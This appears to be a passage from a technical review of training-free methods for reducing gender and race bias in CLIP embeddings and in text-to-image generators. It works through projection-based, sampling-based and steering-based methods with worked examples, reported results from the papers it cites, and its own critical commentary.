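In a two-dimensional example, let the first number in each vector stand for neutral content and the second for a position between female and male. Suppose "CEO" is (0.8, 0.6), "man" is (0.6, 0.8) and "woman" is (0.6, −0.8), all of length 1. The CEO vector has a cosine of 0.96 with "man" and 0 with "woman". The attribute direction is (0, 1.6), so P sets the second number to zero. The CEO vector becomes (0.8, 0), which is (1, 0) when rescaled to length 1. Its cosine with both "man" and "woman" is then 0.6.

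*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt embeddings themselves as the columns of A, rather than their differences. The edited query then has a cosine of zero with both prompts, which is a stronger condition than equal similarity. In the example, this would delete the CEO vector completely, because "man" and "woman" together span the whole plane. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so most of the content survives, but the query also loses anything the two prompts have in common, such as being a photo of a person. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and uses differences instead.

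### Calibrating the projection with pairs

A few prompts may describe an attribute badly. The difference between "male doctor" and "female doctor" need not run parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", and projection misses whatever the chosen prompts fail to capture. Chuang and colleagues therefore adjust the matrix with a set S of prompt pairs that should mean the same once gender is gone. Writing P₀ for the plain projection matrix, they look for a P that stays close to P₀ and brings each pair together:

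minimise ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pz_i − Pz_j‖²

The number λ sets the weight of the second aim. Let D be the average of (z_i − z_j)(z_i − z_j)ᵀ over the pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives P(I + λD) = P₀, and therefore

P* = P₀(I + λD)⁻¹

The new factor shrinks each direction according to how much the pairs differ along it. If their mean squared difference along a direction is δ, the factor multiplies that direction by 1/(1 + λδ). With λ = 1,000, the value Chuang and colleagues use for classification, a direction with δ = 0.01 keeps 9% of its length, while one with δ = 0.00001 keeps 99%. Computing this requires no labeled images or network training.

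Calibrated projection outperformed plain projection when Chuang and colleagues tested CLIP on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. CLIP classified hair as blond or dark, and they recorded the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and hair colour. For a large version of CLIP, this accuracy was 72.8% without projection, 71.1% with plain projection and 76.1% with calibrated projection.

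The image search test used FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by gender, race and age. It ran ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and computed MaxSkew over the first 1,000 results, with equal shares as the target.

| CLIP version | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, original | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.797 |
| ViT-B/32, calibrated | 0.102 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| ViT-L/14, original | 0.206 | 0.768 | 0.703 |
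| ViT-L/14, calibrated | 0.200 | 0.461 | 0.662 |

A gender skew of 0.206 means that about 61% of results are from one gender, and a skew of 0.102 means about 55%. On the larger model, ViT-L/14, gender skew hardly changed, but race skew fell more than on the smaller model.

A further measurement suggests why using one matrix for all queries has limits. Chuang and colleagues fitted the calibration factor, without P₀ and with λ = 500, to male–female pairs of prompts for 80 occupations. The average distance between the two prompts in a pair fell from 0.56 to 0.14 for these occupations and from 0.54 to 0.16 for 20 occupations outside the fitting set, so the matrix carries over well to new words. If every pair had differed along one shared direction, the formula would have brought the distance below 0.01, so part of the difference between a "male nurse" and a "female nurse" must be specific to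 nurses.

### A separate subspace for each query

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes new attribute directions for each query. Given "a picture of a nurse", a small language model writes "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse". The differences between the embeddings of these prompts and that of the original query become columns of A. A also includes the embeddings of generic prompts, such as "a picture of a man", as columns. BendVLM then applies the ordinary projection formula.

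The projected query is orthogonal to every text direction in A, but search compares it with pictures, and according to a lemma in the paper, orthogonality does not in general make the query equally similar to the pictures of each group. In a variation on the earlier example, suppose the relevant pictures of male nurses have a mean embedding of μ₁ = (0.7, 0.5) and those of female nurses μ₂ = (0.5, −0.5). The projected query (1, 0) has no gender component, yet its average similarity is 0.7 to the pictures of men and 0.5 to those of women. The pictures of men would fill the top of the results because they match the neutral content better.

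BendVLM's other step corrects for this with a reference set of images that carry group labels. From each group it takes the 100 images most similar to the query. It then looks for the vector closest to z′ whose average similarity to the two sets is equal. For two groups the solution is

z* ∝ z′ + λ(μ₁ − μ₂), with λ = (μ₁ · z′ − μ₂ · z′) / (2μ₁ · μ₂ − μ₁ · μ₁ − μ₂ · μ₂)

The λ here is unrelated to Chuang and colleagues' weight. If we write d for μ₁ − μ₂, the denominator is −d · d, and the formula reduces to z* ∝ z′ − ((d · z′) / (d · d)) d. This is another projection, but it removes the difference between the two groups' mean image embeddings, whereas the earlier step removed differences between texts. In the example, d = (0.2, 1) and z* is proportional to (0.96, −0.19), which is equally similar to both sets of nurses. However, z* leans slightly towards "female" on the text axis, so equalising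 the images has partly undone the earlier step. There is no such formula for more than two groups, so BendVLM uses a numerical solver.

Gerych and colleagues compared the methods on queries containing negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". They measured MaxSkew against each group's share of the collection. The figures below are for gender.

| Method | FairFace, ViT-B/16 | FairFace, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
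|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.338 | 0.300 | 0.749 | 0.702 |
| Plain projection | 0.520 | 0.155 | 0.284 | 0.291 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.223 |
| BendVLM | 0.080 | 0.086 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

Projection from text alone is unreliable. Both versions cut gender skew by more than half on CelebA and by a little under half on FairFace with the larger model. On FairFace with the smaller model, they made it much worse. The value of 0.606 there means that one gender appeared at about 1.8 times its share of the collection. The lemma would lead one to expect this, since equal similarity to two texts guarantees nothing about similarity to images. BendVLM reduced gender skew in every setting. Race skew was harder to reduce. On FairFace with the smaller model, BendVLM lowered MaxSkew for race from 0.808 to 0.553, while plain projection left it at 0.808.

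In Gerych and colleagues' test of hair-colour searches on CelebA with the smaller model, both steps reduced skew, but only text projection raised accuracy. They measured accuracy as the chance that a picture with the requested hair colour outranks one without it, for whichever gender had the worse result. The original model had an accuracy of 0.701 and a skew of 0.377. Text projection alone raised accuracy to 0.772 and reduced skew to 0.299, while equalising the pictures alone reduced skew to 0.256. Using both steps gave an accuracy of 0.772 and a skew of 0.191.

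In the main tests, the reference images came from the same dataset as the images to be searched, an advantage few operators would have. When Gerych and colleagues used FairFace as the reference for searches in CelebA, skew on the smaller model was 0.220, still far below the original 0.377, and skew on the larger model was slightly lower than with matching references. The reference images therefore need not come from the same source, but somebody has to label them by group.

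Correcting for one attribute can also increase bias in another. After BendVLM corrected FairFace searches for gender, race skew rose by 25% on one measure and 38% on the other. Plain and calibrated projection also raised race skew. It barely changed when Gerych and colleagues left out the text projection and only equalised the images, which suggests that the projection caused the increase. An operator who corrects for gender therefore needs to measure race skew as well.

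### Stopping short of full projection

All of these methods try to remove the demographic component completely. Lian and colleagues argue for removing only some of it, because the edit also moves the embedding away from its original meaning. They first ask GPT-5 for many ways of naming each group, such as "a man doctor" and "a masculine doctor", and average the resulting embeddings into one prototype per group. The differences between prototypes span the attribute subspace. An intersection such as dark-skinned women can have its own prototype.

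Any embedding e of length 1 then splits into an attribute part e∥ inside that subspace and a neutral part e⊥ at right angles to it. Lian and colleagues rebuild the embedding with a smaller attribute part α:

u = α e∥/‖e∥‖ + √(1 − α²) e⊥/‖e⊥‖

Two quantities pull in opposite directions. The leakage is α itself, the length of the attribute part that remains. The self-utility loss is 1 minus the cosine between the new and old embeddings:

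V(α) = 1 − α‖e∥‖ − √(1 − α²) ‖e⊥‖

The CEO vector from the earlier example has an attribute part of 0.6 and a neutral part of 0.8. Leaving it alone means α = 0.6 and no loss. Full projection means α = 0 and a loss of 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. Every value in between is Pareto-optimal, meaning that less leakage always costs more self-utility, so that label alone cannot pick a winner. Lian and colleagues express each quantity as a fraction of its largest value and choose the α at which the two fractions are equal. Their Theorem 1 gives it directly:

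α* = (E − ‖e⊥‖ √(E² − ‖e∥‖²)) / (E² + ‖e⊥‖²), with E = ‖e∥‖ + (1 − ‖e⊥‖)/‖e∥‖

In the example, E = 0.6 + 0.2/0.6 = 0.933. The square root is √(0.871 − 0.36) = 0.715, so α* = (0.933 − 0.572)/(0.871 + 0.64) = 0.239, which is 40% of the original 0.6. Putting 0.239 into V gives 1 − 0.143 − 0.777 = 0.080, which is also 40% of the maximum loss of 0.20, as the theorem requires.

| Embedding | α | Leakage left | Self-utility loss | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" |
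|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.600 | 100% | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Lian and colleagues | 0.239 | 40% | 0.080 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Full projection | 0 | 0% | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The edited query is still about twice as similar to "man" as to "woman", so it does not meet the paper's own definition of fairness, which is equal similarity. The method leaves about 40% of the demographic component in most queries. The share left ranges only from 38%, when that component is tiny, to 50%, when it is almost the whole embedding.

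That proportion follows from the decision to rescale. The paper presents α* as the best choice when nobody knows how to weigh fairness against utility, but it states the problem in unscaled quantities and rescales them only in the proof. Solving the problem as stated would give α = 0.129 in the example, which leaves 22% of the leakage and lowers self-utility by 0.129. Neither answer is wrong, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other.

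Lian and colleagues' utility guarantee limits how much editing an image embedding and a text embedding can change the match between them. They prove that the cosine changes by at most √(2ℓ_I) + √(2ℓ_T), where ℓ_I and ℓ_T are the self-utility losses of the image and text. If both embeddings split into components of 0.6 and 0.8, this bound is 0.80 for their method and 1.26 for full projection. The largest possible changes for this split are actually 0.61 and 0.72, so the bound is loose, especially for full projection. Even these exact figures are of little practical use, because a good match in CLIP scores only about 0.3, so an edit could satisfy the theorem and still ruin every search result.

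Whether the method preserves quality must therefore be tested, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover task performance. They searched Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, using captions with gendered words removed. MaxSkew for gender over the first 1,000 results fell from 0.203 to 0.118, while the share of captions with the correct photograph among the first five results fell only from 91.0% to 90.4%. With plain projection, skew was 0.141 and that share was 84.4%.

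This does not show that partial removal works better than full removal, because the two methods differ in other ways. Lian and colleagues edit the image embeddings as well as the text, and when they edited only the text, skew was 0.133, close to the 0.141 of plain projection. Their ablations vary the prompts, the language model and the choice of encoder but keep the rule for α fixed. Running their method with α = 0 would have shown whether partial removal works better.

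The benefit was smaller for classification. The average gap between men and women in how often CLIP correctly recognised an occupation fell from 8.9 to 8.3 percentage points on FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled by occupation. Accuracy was essentially unchanged.

### Single coordinates or whole directions

A simpler approach is to find the numbers in an embedding that encode gender and overwrite them. Jung and colleagues do this with SFID (Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing). It trains a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to predict gender from image embeddings and picks the 100 of the 512 coordinates that the forest relies on most. It then replaces each one with that coordinate's average over the images whose gender was hardest for the forest to predict.

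A demographic direction rarely lines up with a few coordinates, which weakens this approach. If a gender direction were spread evenly over all 512 coordinates, overwriting 100 of them would remove less than a fifth of its squared length. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SFID's assumptions on FairFace in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*. Among the 100 most important coordinates for each attribute, gender and race shared 37, age and gender 31, and age and race 20. They call this severe entanglement, but two random sets of 100 coordinates out of 512 would share about 19.5 on average, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would produce. The overlap between gender and race is almost twice that, and overwriting the gender coordinates would also overwrite more than a third of those most useful for race.

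The coordinates most important for gender also differ between datasets. The top 100 on FairFace and the top 100 on FACET had 40 in common, about double the number expected by chance. The ranking is therefore somewhat stable, but most of the coordinates that SFID learns to overwrite on one dataset are not in the top 100 on the other.

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), returns to directions but learns them from labelled images. It proceeds as follows:

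1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses, by projection.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and remove its direction too, repeating as often as desired.
4. Add back a neutral component, the average of the hard-to-predict images along the removed directions.

If the rows of U are the removed directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edited embedding is

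x″ = (I − UᵀU)x + UᵀU x̄

where x̄ is the neutral average. I − UᵀU is the same projection matrix as before with A = Uᵀ, because AᵀA is then the identity. The last term is identical for every image, so it cannot reveal anyone's gender. Adding it raised accuracy in an occupation-labelling test by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points and left the demographic-parity gap about the same.

To measure how much demographic information each method removes, Zhao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the attribute from the edited embeddings. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for the attribute each edit was meant to remove.

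| Edit to FairFace embeddings | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SFID, 100 coordinates | 94.0 | 70.9 | 59.6 |
| SPD, 1 direction | 92.9 | 71.5 | 60.2 |
| SPD, 5 directions | 67.7 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| SPD, 10 directions | 59.3 | 19.1 | 29.6 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

Removing five directions out of 512 took away most of the probe's ability to tell men from women. Removing a single direction, or overwriting a fifth of the embedding, had almost no effect. This is a potential problem for any method that represents gender by the difference between two prompts, because that difference is a single direction. However, the directions here came from images, and prompt pairs might capture different ones.

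Removing more directions damages other information, to a degree that depends on the attribute. The probe could still identify race and age about as well as before after ten gender directions were removed. Removing ten age directions, however, reduced its accuracy from 71.4% to 30.8% for race and from 94.7% to 55.5% for gender, which hid gender more thoroughly than removing the gender directions did. The later age directions evidently encode much besides age, so removing age completely would also remove much other information.

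### Hidden or removed

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that debiasing methods for word embeddings cover up gender bias without removing it. The same objection applies to all methods that remove demographic directions from CLIP embeddings. If an operator removes the direction between "man" and "woman", the vector for "nurse" may become equally similar to both words but still sit close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". A classifier could use those relationships to work out which occupations people associate with women. Chuang and colleagues cite the paper as a reason for not relying on a few prompts to define the directions.

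The probe results support the objection. Linear probes still recovered gender with 92.9% accuracy after the best single direction was removed, and with 59.3% accuracy, which is above chance, after ten were removed. A more flexible classifier might recover information that a linear one cannot, so 59.3% is better read as a lower limit on how accurately gender can be recovered.

How much the remaining gender information matters depends on how the embedding is used. An image search ranks pictures by their cosine with a single query vector. If that cosine favours neither gender, it doesn't matter that a classifier could still recover gender from the rest of the vector. SFID left gender 94.0% decodable but cut search skew by more than half in one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. Balanced search results don't require a low probe score, and BendVLM's lemma shows that orthogonality to the text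 directions doesn't guarantee them. A method should be judged by decodability or skew, depending on its use.

The objection is stronger when another model is trained on the edited embeddings. A company that trained a recruitment classifier on them could reintroduce the skew, because the classifier would learn to use any remaining gender information that helped predict past hiring decisions. Text embeddings that condition an image generator are an intermediate case, since the generator uses far more of the information in the vector than a single cosine similarity does.

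Completely erasing gender from the embeddings would hurt searches such as "a female doctor", where the user wants gender to count. Gerych and colleagues assume that queries do not name a group and suggest that a language model or a word list could filter out those that do. Because ordinary searches sometimes need gender information, the operator needs a way to decide when to suppress it.

### Deciding for each query whether to correct it

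Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, make that decision automatically. Their method finds the best match y* for a query q and compares two similarities: that of y* to the query, and the average similarity of y* to a set A of examples that represent demographic groups, such as "a photo of a woman". It applies a correction only if

S(q, y*) − average of S(a, y*) over a in A < 0.02

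Suppose the best-matching image for "a photo of a doctor" has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the query and an average similarity of 0.25 with the group prompts. The difference is 0.01, so the correction switches on. If the best-matching image for "a photo of a golden retriever" scores 0.30 and 0.15, the difference is 0.15 and the correction stays off.

The correction is a short run of reinforcement learning rather than a projection. It updates the text encoder, or the image encoder when the query is an image, to increase a reward. Part of the reward measures how well the candidate images match the query, as scored by a frozen copy of CLIP. When the correction is on, the method also lowers the reward for candidates from over-represented groups and raises it for those from under-represented groups. If men make up 80% of the candidates against a target of 50%, an image that clearly shows a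 man gets a penalty proportional to 0.3, and one that clearly shows a woman gets a bonus of the same size. After at most ten updates, the method answers the query and restores the original weights. Because the weights change temporarily, the method fits the definition of an inference-time intervention only loosely.

The case for applying the balancing reward selectively rests on an ablation by Han and colleagues, which measured skew as well as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test. Applying the reward to every query gave a MaxSkew of 0.149 and an ImageNet accuracy of 54.0%. Applying it selectively gave almost the same MaxSkew, 0.151, with an accuracy of 70.4%. Pictures of objects have no demographic skew to correct, so applying the correction to them only lowers accuracy.

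When UTKFace, another set of labelled faces, supplied the group information, gender skew on FACET fell from 0.478 to 0.053, but age skew barely changed, from 0.744 to 0.742. Han and colleagues suggest that recognising age depends on fine facial detail, which photographs taken at a distance often lack. They also report that ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, but most of that gain came from using a larger CLIP model to compute the reward. When the reward model was the same size as the model being corrected, accuracy was 68.7% and the reduction in skew on UTKFace was unchanged.

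In Han and colleagues' test, the decision rule switched the correction on for 99.9% of UTKFace queries, 99.8% of FACET queries and 0.1% of ImageNet queries. But this was an easy test, because it mostly required telling people from objects. It is harder to tell "a doctor" from "a female doctor" or "the King of France", which is also a problem for prompt rewriting. Judging by the formula, a picture that matches "a female doctor" is likely to be similar to the group prompts too, which would switch the correction on even though the user has asked for one gender. Han and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which the rule can leave a query about a person uncorrected because a prominent object or setting dominates the best match.

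Selective correction is also slow in this form. On one graphics processor, the original model took 4.5 milliseconds per query. The method took 111 milliseconds with the correction off, because it still tunes the encoder for better matches, and 467 with it on. However, the decision rule does not depend on reinforcement learning. An operator could use the same comparison to decide when to apply a projection matrix, which would avoid nearly all of the extra time, though Han and colleagues did not test that combination.

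## Changing the text embedding that conditions an image generator

In CLIP search, a query vector only needs to be equally similar to pictures of men and of women, but an image generator has to turn its vector into a picture of a particular person. If an operator makes the embedding for "CEO" neutral, the generator may draw men and women about equally often, keep drawing its default group, or draw androgynous figures.

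### Neutralising the embedding or sampling a group

Neutralising methods remove the demographic part of the embedding and use the same edited vector for every image. Sampling methods pick a group for each image and add a vector that represents it, much as a prompt intervention adds "female" to a share of prompts.

A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let g be the embedding's position on a gender axis, from −1 (clearly male) to 1 (clearly female), and suppose that the generator draws a woman with probability

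P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−8(g − 0.4)))

The share of images showing women rises steeply with g and reaches one half at g = 0.4, so the embedding must be shifted towards female to give an even split. Neutralising sets g = 0, which gives 4% women. Sampling sets g = 1 for half the images and g = −1 for the rest, which gives 99% women in the first half, almost none in the second, and nearly 50% overall. Neutralising balances the images only if the share reaches one half at g = 0, whereas sampling works as long as the two ends of the axis reliably produce women and men.

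The numbers in this model are invented, but real generators have off-centre tipping points too. *Embedding Arithmetic* describes a test on FLUX.1-dev that added gender vectors of increasing strength. Images of carpenters switched from male to female at about 0.75, but images of nurses did not switch to male until about 1.5. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on firefighters with an embedding they had already neutralised, and the switch came at a slightly positive value instead of zero. They attribute this to male-dominated prompts in the data they used to find the gender direction.

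*Embedding Arithmetic* also tests an adapted version of Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection, a neutralising method. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised the minority gender's share to roughly 30% for both firefighters and mechanics, but every nurse was still the same gender.

### FairImagen: fair principal component analysis plus noise

FairImagen, the projection method whose medieval blacksmiths stayed mostly male, combines both strategies. Fu and colleagues start with a small set of prompts that name a group, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", and average each prompt's token embeddings into one pooled vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) would then find the d directions along which these vectors vary most and discard the rest. Fair PCA adds a penalty for directions that separate the groups:

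minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖², subject to PᵀP = I

The columns of P are the directions to keep, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, so the first term rewards keeping variation. B has one row per group, representing that group's mean embedding, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The edited embedding is PPᵀe.

Suppose the prompts vary along three axes, with a variance of 5 for activity, 4 for gender and 1 for background. With d = 2, ordinary PCA keeps activity and gender. If the penalty term ‖BP‖² is 4 for the gender axis and 0 for the others, the gender axis scores 4 − 4λ. When λ exceeds 0.75, this is less than the background axis's score of 1, so fair PCA keeps activity and background.

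The projections used for image search delete only a few directions, whereas fair PCA also discards directions unrelated to gender if the training prompts vary little along them. Fu and colleagues varied the number of retained directions from 200 to 2,000 and found that keeping fewer generally improved the fairness scores but lowered prompt fidelity and image quality. They suggest that the extra directions carry non-linear traces of group membership, which a linear penalty cannot capture.

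After the projection, FairImagen adds noise along a group direction to the pooled embedding:

e″ = e′ + ε δ ν_g

Here ν_g is the mean embedding of group g minus the overall mean. The method draws δ at random from the positions of that group's training prompts along ν_g, and ε sets the strength. Fu and colleagues describe the noise as a way to stop people from looking too neutral. Their example is a male firefighter who is clean-shaven without noise and bearded with it. One pair of images is weak evidence, but their ablation suggests the noise has a more important effect.

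| Version of FairImagen | Gender fairness | CLIPScore | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise along group directions, sizes drawn from data | 0.455 | 0.808 | 0.567 |
| The same, but always of average size | 0.432 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| The same constant shift for every image | 0.242 | 0.757 | 0.541 |
| Random noise in no particular direction | 0.167 | 0.758 | 0.560 |
| No projection | 0.136 | 0.817 | 0.631 |

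Projection with undirected noise scored barely higher than the version without projection. Most of the improvement came from noise that pushes each image towards a group, which is a form of sampling. Projection still seems to matter because it brings the embedding close enough to the tipping point that a moderate push can change the outcome. When Fu and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 1, fairness improved, especially when they corrected gender and race together, but fidelity and quality declined modestly.

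The paper compares three constructions for handling gender and race together. Putting the gender groups and the race groups side by side in B gave a gender score of 0.227, removing gender and then race gave 0.106, and treating every combination, such as "Asian woman", as its own group gave 0.429. The race scores hardly differed, at 0.345, 0.345 and 0.325 respectively.

Fu and colleagues credit the joint version with avoiding "over-pruning", or removing too much information. That explanation is doubtful, because the joint version must remove at least as much as the side-by-side one. The mean for women is an average of the means for Asian women, Black women and so on, so a projection that removes every combination's direction also removes the gender and race directions. The noise is a more likely cause, because each image now gets one consistent push towards a combined group.

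### Weak Guidance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, first studied the random noise from which each picture starts. They generated pictures of female CEOs, added fresh noise to them and ran Stable Diffusion on them again with the neutral prompt. This produced women more often than ordinary noise did. The researchers conclude that the starting points that lead to women are clustered in "minority regions" and that a small change of guidance can direct the generator there. However, the noised pictures may have kept traces of the original women, which would also explain the result.

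Their method, Weak Guidance, does not depend on this interpretation. It samples a group k for each image and computes a vector from the text encoder φ:

a_k = φ(k) − φ(empty prompt)

For gender, k is "female" or "male". CLIP's text encoder returns one vector for each position in a fixed-length sequence, which holds the words of the prompt, then an end marker, then padding. Weak Guidance adds a_k only from the end marker onwards:

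ĉ_i = c_i + m_i a_k,i

where m_i is 0 for the prompt's own words and 1 for the later positions. The generator receives only ĉ in an initial stretch of denoising steps and then alternates between ĉ and the original embedding c.

Leaving the embeddings of the prompt's words unchanged protects explicit requests. When Kim and colleagues added the "female" vector at every position, prompts that specified "male" produced mostly women, but they produced mostly men when the vector was added only from the end marker on. With the complete method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each of eight occupation prompts that specified "male" produced men in at least 90% of pictures, compared with 29% to 64% for Fair Diffusion, an earlier method that steers the denoising towards a randomly chosen group.

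On neutral prompts for the same eight occupations, the average distance between the minority's share and one half fell from 0.403 to 0.167 with both methods, raising F from 0.19 to 0.67. Three methods that require training ended with average distances between 0.244 and 0.400. Weak Guidance raised the share of women among CEOs from 3% to 39%, but the share of men among nurses only from 0.7% to 3.9%. On ordinary captions, prompt fidelity was essentially unchanged (26.42 before and 26.56 after). The method helped less on other models, where F rose from 0.11 to 0.28 on Stable Diffusion 2, from 0.27 to 0.52 on SDXL and from 0.04 to 0.30 on Stable Diffusion 3.

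Kim and colleagues report much less favourable results in the supplement, from a broader test with 35 occupations and five other phrasings, such as "a CEO in the workplace" and "a CEO digital art". The share of women among CEOs rose only from 3% to 6%. Averaging the published shares for all 35 occupations gives an F of 0.35 without the intervention, 0.37 with Weak Guidance and 0.73 with Fair Diffusion. The main results therefore seem to depend heavily on the template "a photo of a", and the paper does not explain why.

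### Embedding Arithmetic

Embedding Arithmetic also samples a group vector for each image, but averages that vector over several occupations. For an attribute A and K occupation prompts T_k, the vector is

v_A = (1/K) Σ [E(T_k with A) − E(T_k)]

where E is the text encoder. The method scales v_A to length 1, stores it in a look-up table and later adds α v_A to the embedding of a new prompt. The table has 14 vectors, for two genders, four races and their eight combinations. On FLUX.1-dev, the method changes only CLIP's pooled embedding and leaves T5's token embeddings alone.

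Averaging matters because a vector computed from one occupation also carries that occupation's associations. In an ablation in *Embedding Arithmetic*, gender vectors computed from "mechanic" alone left 96% of generated carpenters male. Vectors computed from a balanced set of four occupations made the gender split roughly even, and the final method uses ten occupations.

Its main test covered four occupations outside that set, with 100 images each and α fixed at 1.25. The measure of balance is entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, scaled to run from 0 when all images show one group to 1 when groups have equal shares. Entropy gives uneven splits higher scores than F does. For two groups, an 89–11 split has an entropy of 0.5 but an F of 0.22.

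The paper introduces the Concept Coherence Score to check that a picture still shows the right occupation. The score is the average probability that three visual question-answering models assign to "yes" when given the question "Is the person in this image a carpenter?" This avoids using CLIP to judge pictures that CLIP helped to condition. In a validation with 30 images per set, real and generated carpenters had median scores above 0.45, while unrelated images scored below 0.25. But telling carpenters from unrelated images is an easy test. The score could also fall for a female carpenter because the judging models associate the job with men.

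The table averages the published results over firefighters, mechanics, flight attendants and nurses. Concept Algebra is an earlier method that edits the generator's noise predictions.

| Model and method | Gender entropy | Race entropy | Concept coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unmodified | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
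| Embedding Arithmetic, gender only | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Embedding Arithmetic, gender and race | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, unmodified | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Embedding Arithmetic, gender only | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Embedding Arithmetic, gender and race | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

These are large improvements with almost no measured downside, but four occupations are a small sample and some results were weaker. With combined vectors, the gender entropy of FLUX.1-dev's nurses was 0.68, which means the less common gender made up about 18% of them. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's flight attendants, it was 0.53, or about 12%. A combined vector is the same length as a gender vector but also has to change race, so it may shift gender too little. A higher α would help with such occupations,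 but only up to a point, because concept coherence dropped sharply when α exceeded 3.0 in the test on nurses and carpenters.

The pooled embedding affects the whole picture, so the method suits portraits better than groups. For "a team of doctors", one sampled vector could make every doctor look alike. The method also cannot assign different genders to two people in the same scene.

### Text Embedding Steering

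A fixed vector may be too weak for nurses and stronger than necessary for carpenters. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, address this with Text Embedding Steering, which adjusts the embedding separately for each image while the generator is running. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Generate a quick preview from each random seed, using few denoising steps, and let CLIP score how male or female the person looks.
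2. Rank the previews and assign a male target to one half and a female target to the other.
3. Start the full generation. Between steps 4 and 19 of 40, estimate the finished picture from the current latent and the predicted noise, and decode it.
4. Compare this estimate with the target, the opposite description and the original prompt, and change the embedding by gradient descent before the next step.

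The quantity that the method minimises has three parts:

L = λ_a · (−log [e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ))]) + λ_p (1 − s₃) + γ‖Δe‖²

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the estimated picture's CLIP similarities to the target, the opposite description and the original prompt, and Δe is the change made to the embedding. The first term pushes towards the assigned gender, with τ controlling how sharply it favours the target. The second term preserves the occupation, and the third keeps the change small. The ranking assigns the female targets to the seeds that already lean female, so less change is needed.

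Kim, Kim and Baik used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 600 images per run for six occupations. Their skew measure, Bias-O, is 0 when all groups are equally frequent. The FairFace classifier labels the images, so CLIP is not used to evaluate its own results. Prompt fidelity here is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100, taken from the gender test.

| Method | Gender skew | Race skew | Prompt fidelity |
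|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.85 | 0.63 | 29.90 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.43 | 0.49 | 28.20 |
| Ethical appeal in the prompt | 0.42 | 0.55 | 29.25 |
| LightFair, which fine-tunes the text encoder | 0.33 | 0.40 | 30.82 |
| Text Embedding Steering | 0.26 | 0.15 | 30.08 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender skew fell further, from 0.73 to 0.09, compared with 0.30 for LightFair. Most of the effect comes from the repeated updates. In an ablation where the unmodified model had a gender skew of 0.82, the repeated updates alone reduced it to 0.29, while a single early update alone reduced it only to 0.81.

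The evidence on image quality is mixed. With the main prompt template, FID improved from 259 to 226 in the gender test. But the reference images came from FairFace, which is balanced by race, so more diverse output tends to score better. With the template "a photo of a", FID was 304, compared with a listed baseline of 275. That baseline row is identical to the Stable Diffusion 1.5 row elsewhere in the paper, which suggests a copying error and makes the size of the deterioration uncertain.

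On one graphics processor, the method also increased the time per image nearly twelvefold, from 3.2 to 37.3 seconds, and peak memory from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes.

### Prompt vectors learned from pictures

Words are a poor tool for attributes such as skin tone, which people describe inconsistently. ITI-GEN, a 2023 method by Cheng Zhang and colleagues, learns from labelled photographs instead. It appends three artificial tokens to the prompt for each group and trains their vectors by minimising

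L = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔP)

ΔI is the difference between the CLIP embeddings of two groups' photographs, and ΔP is the difference between the embeddings of the two groups' extended prompts. ITI-GEN also samples across groups, giving the generator each group's prompt equally often.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) found in *FairQueue* that some of the resulting pictures contained dogs, and several contained distorted faces or vague cartoons. They suspect that ΔI captures more than the intended attribute. Photographs of smiling and unsmiling people may also differ in pose, hair and accessories, and the tokens would then learn those differences too.

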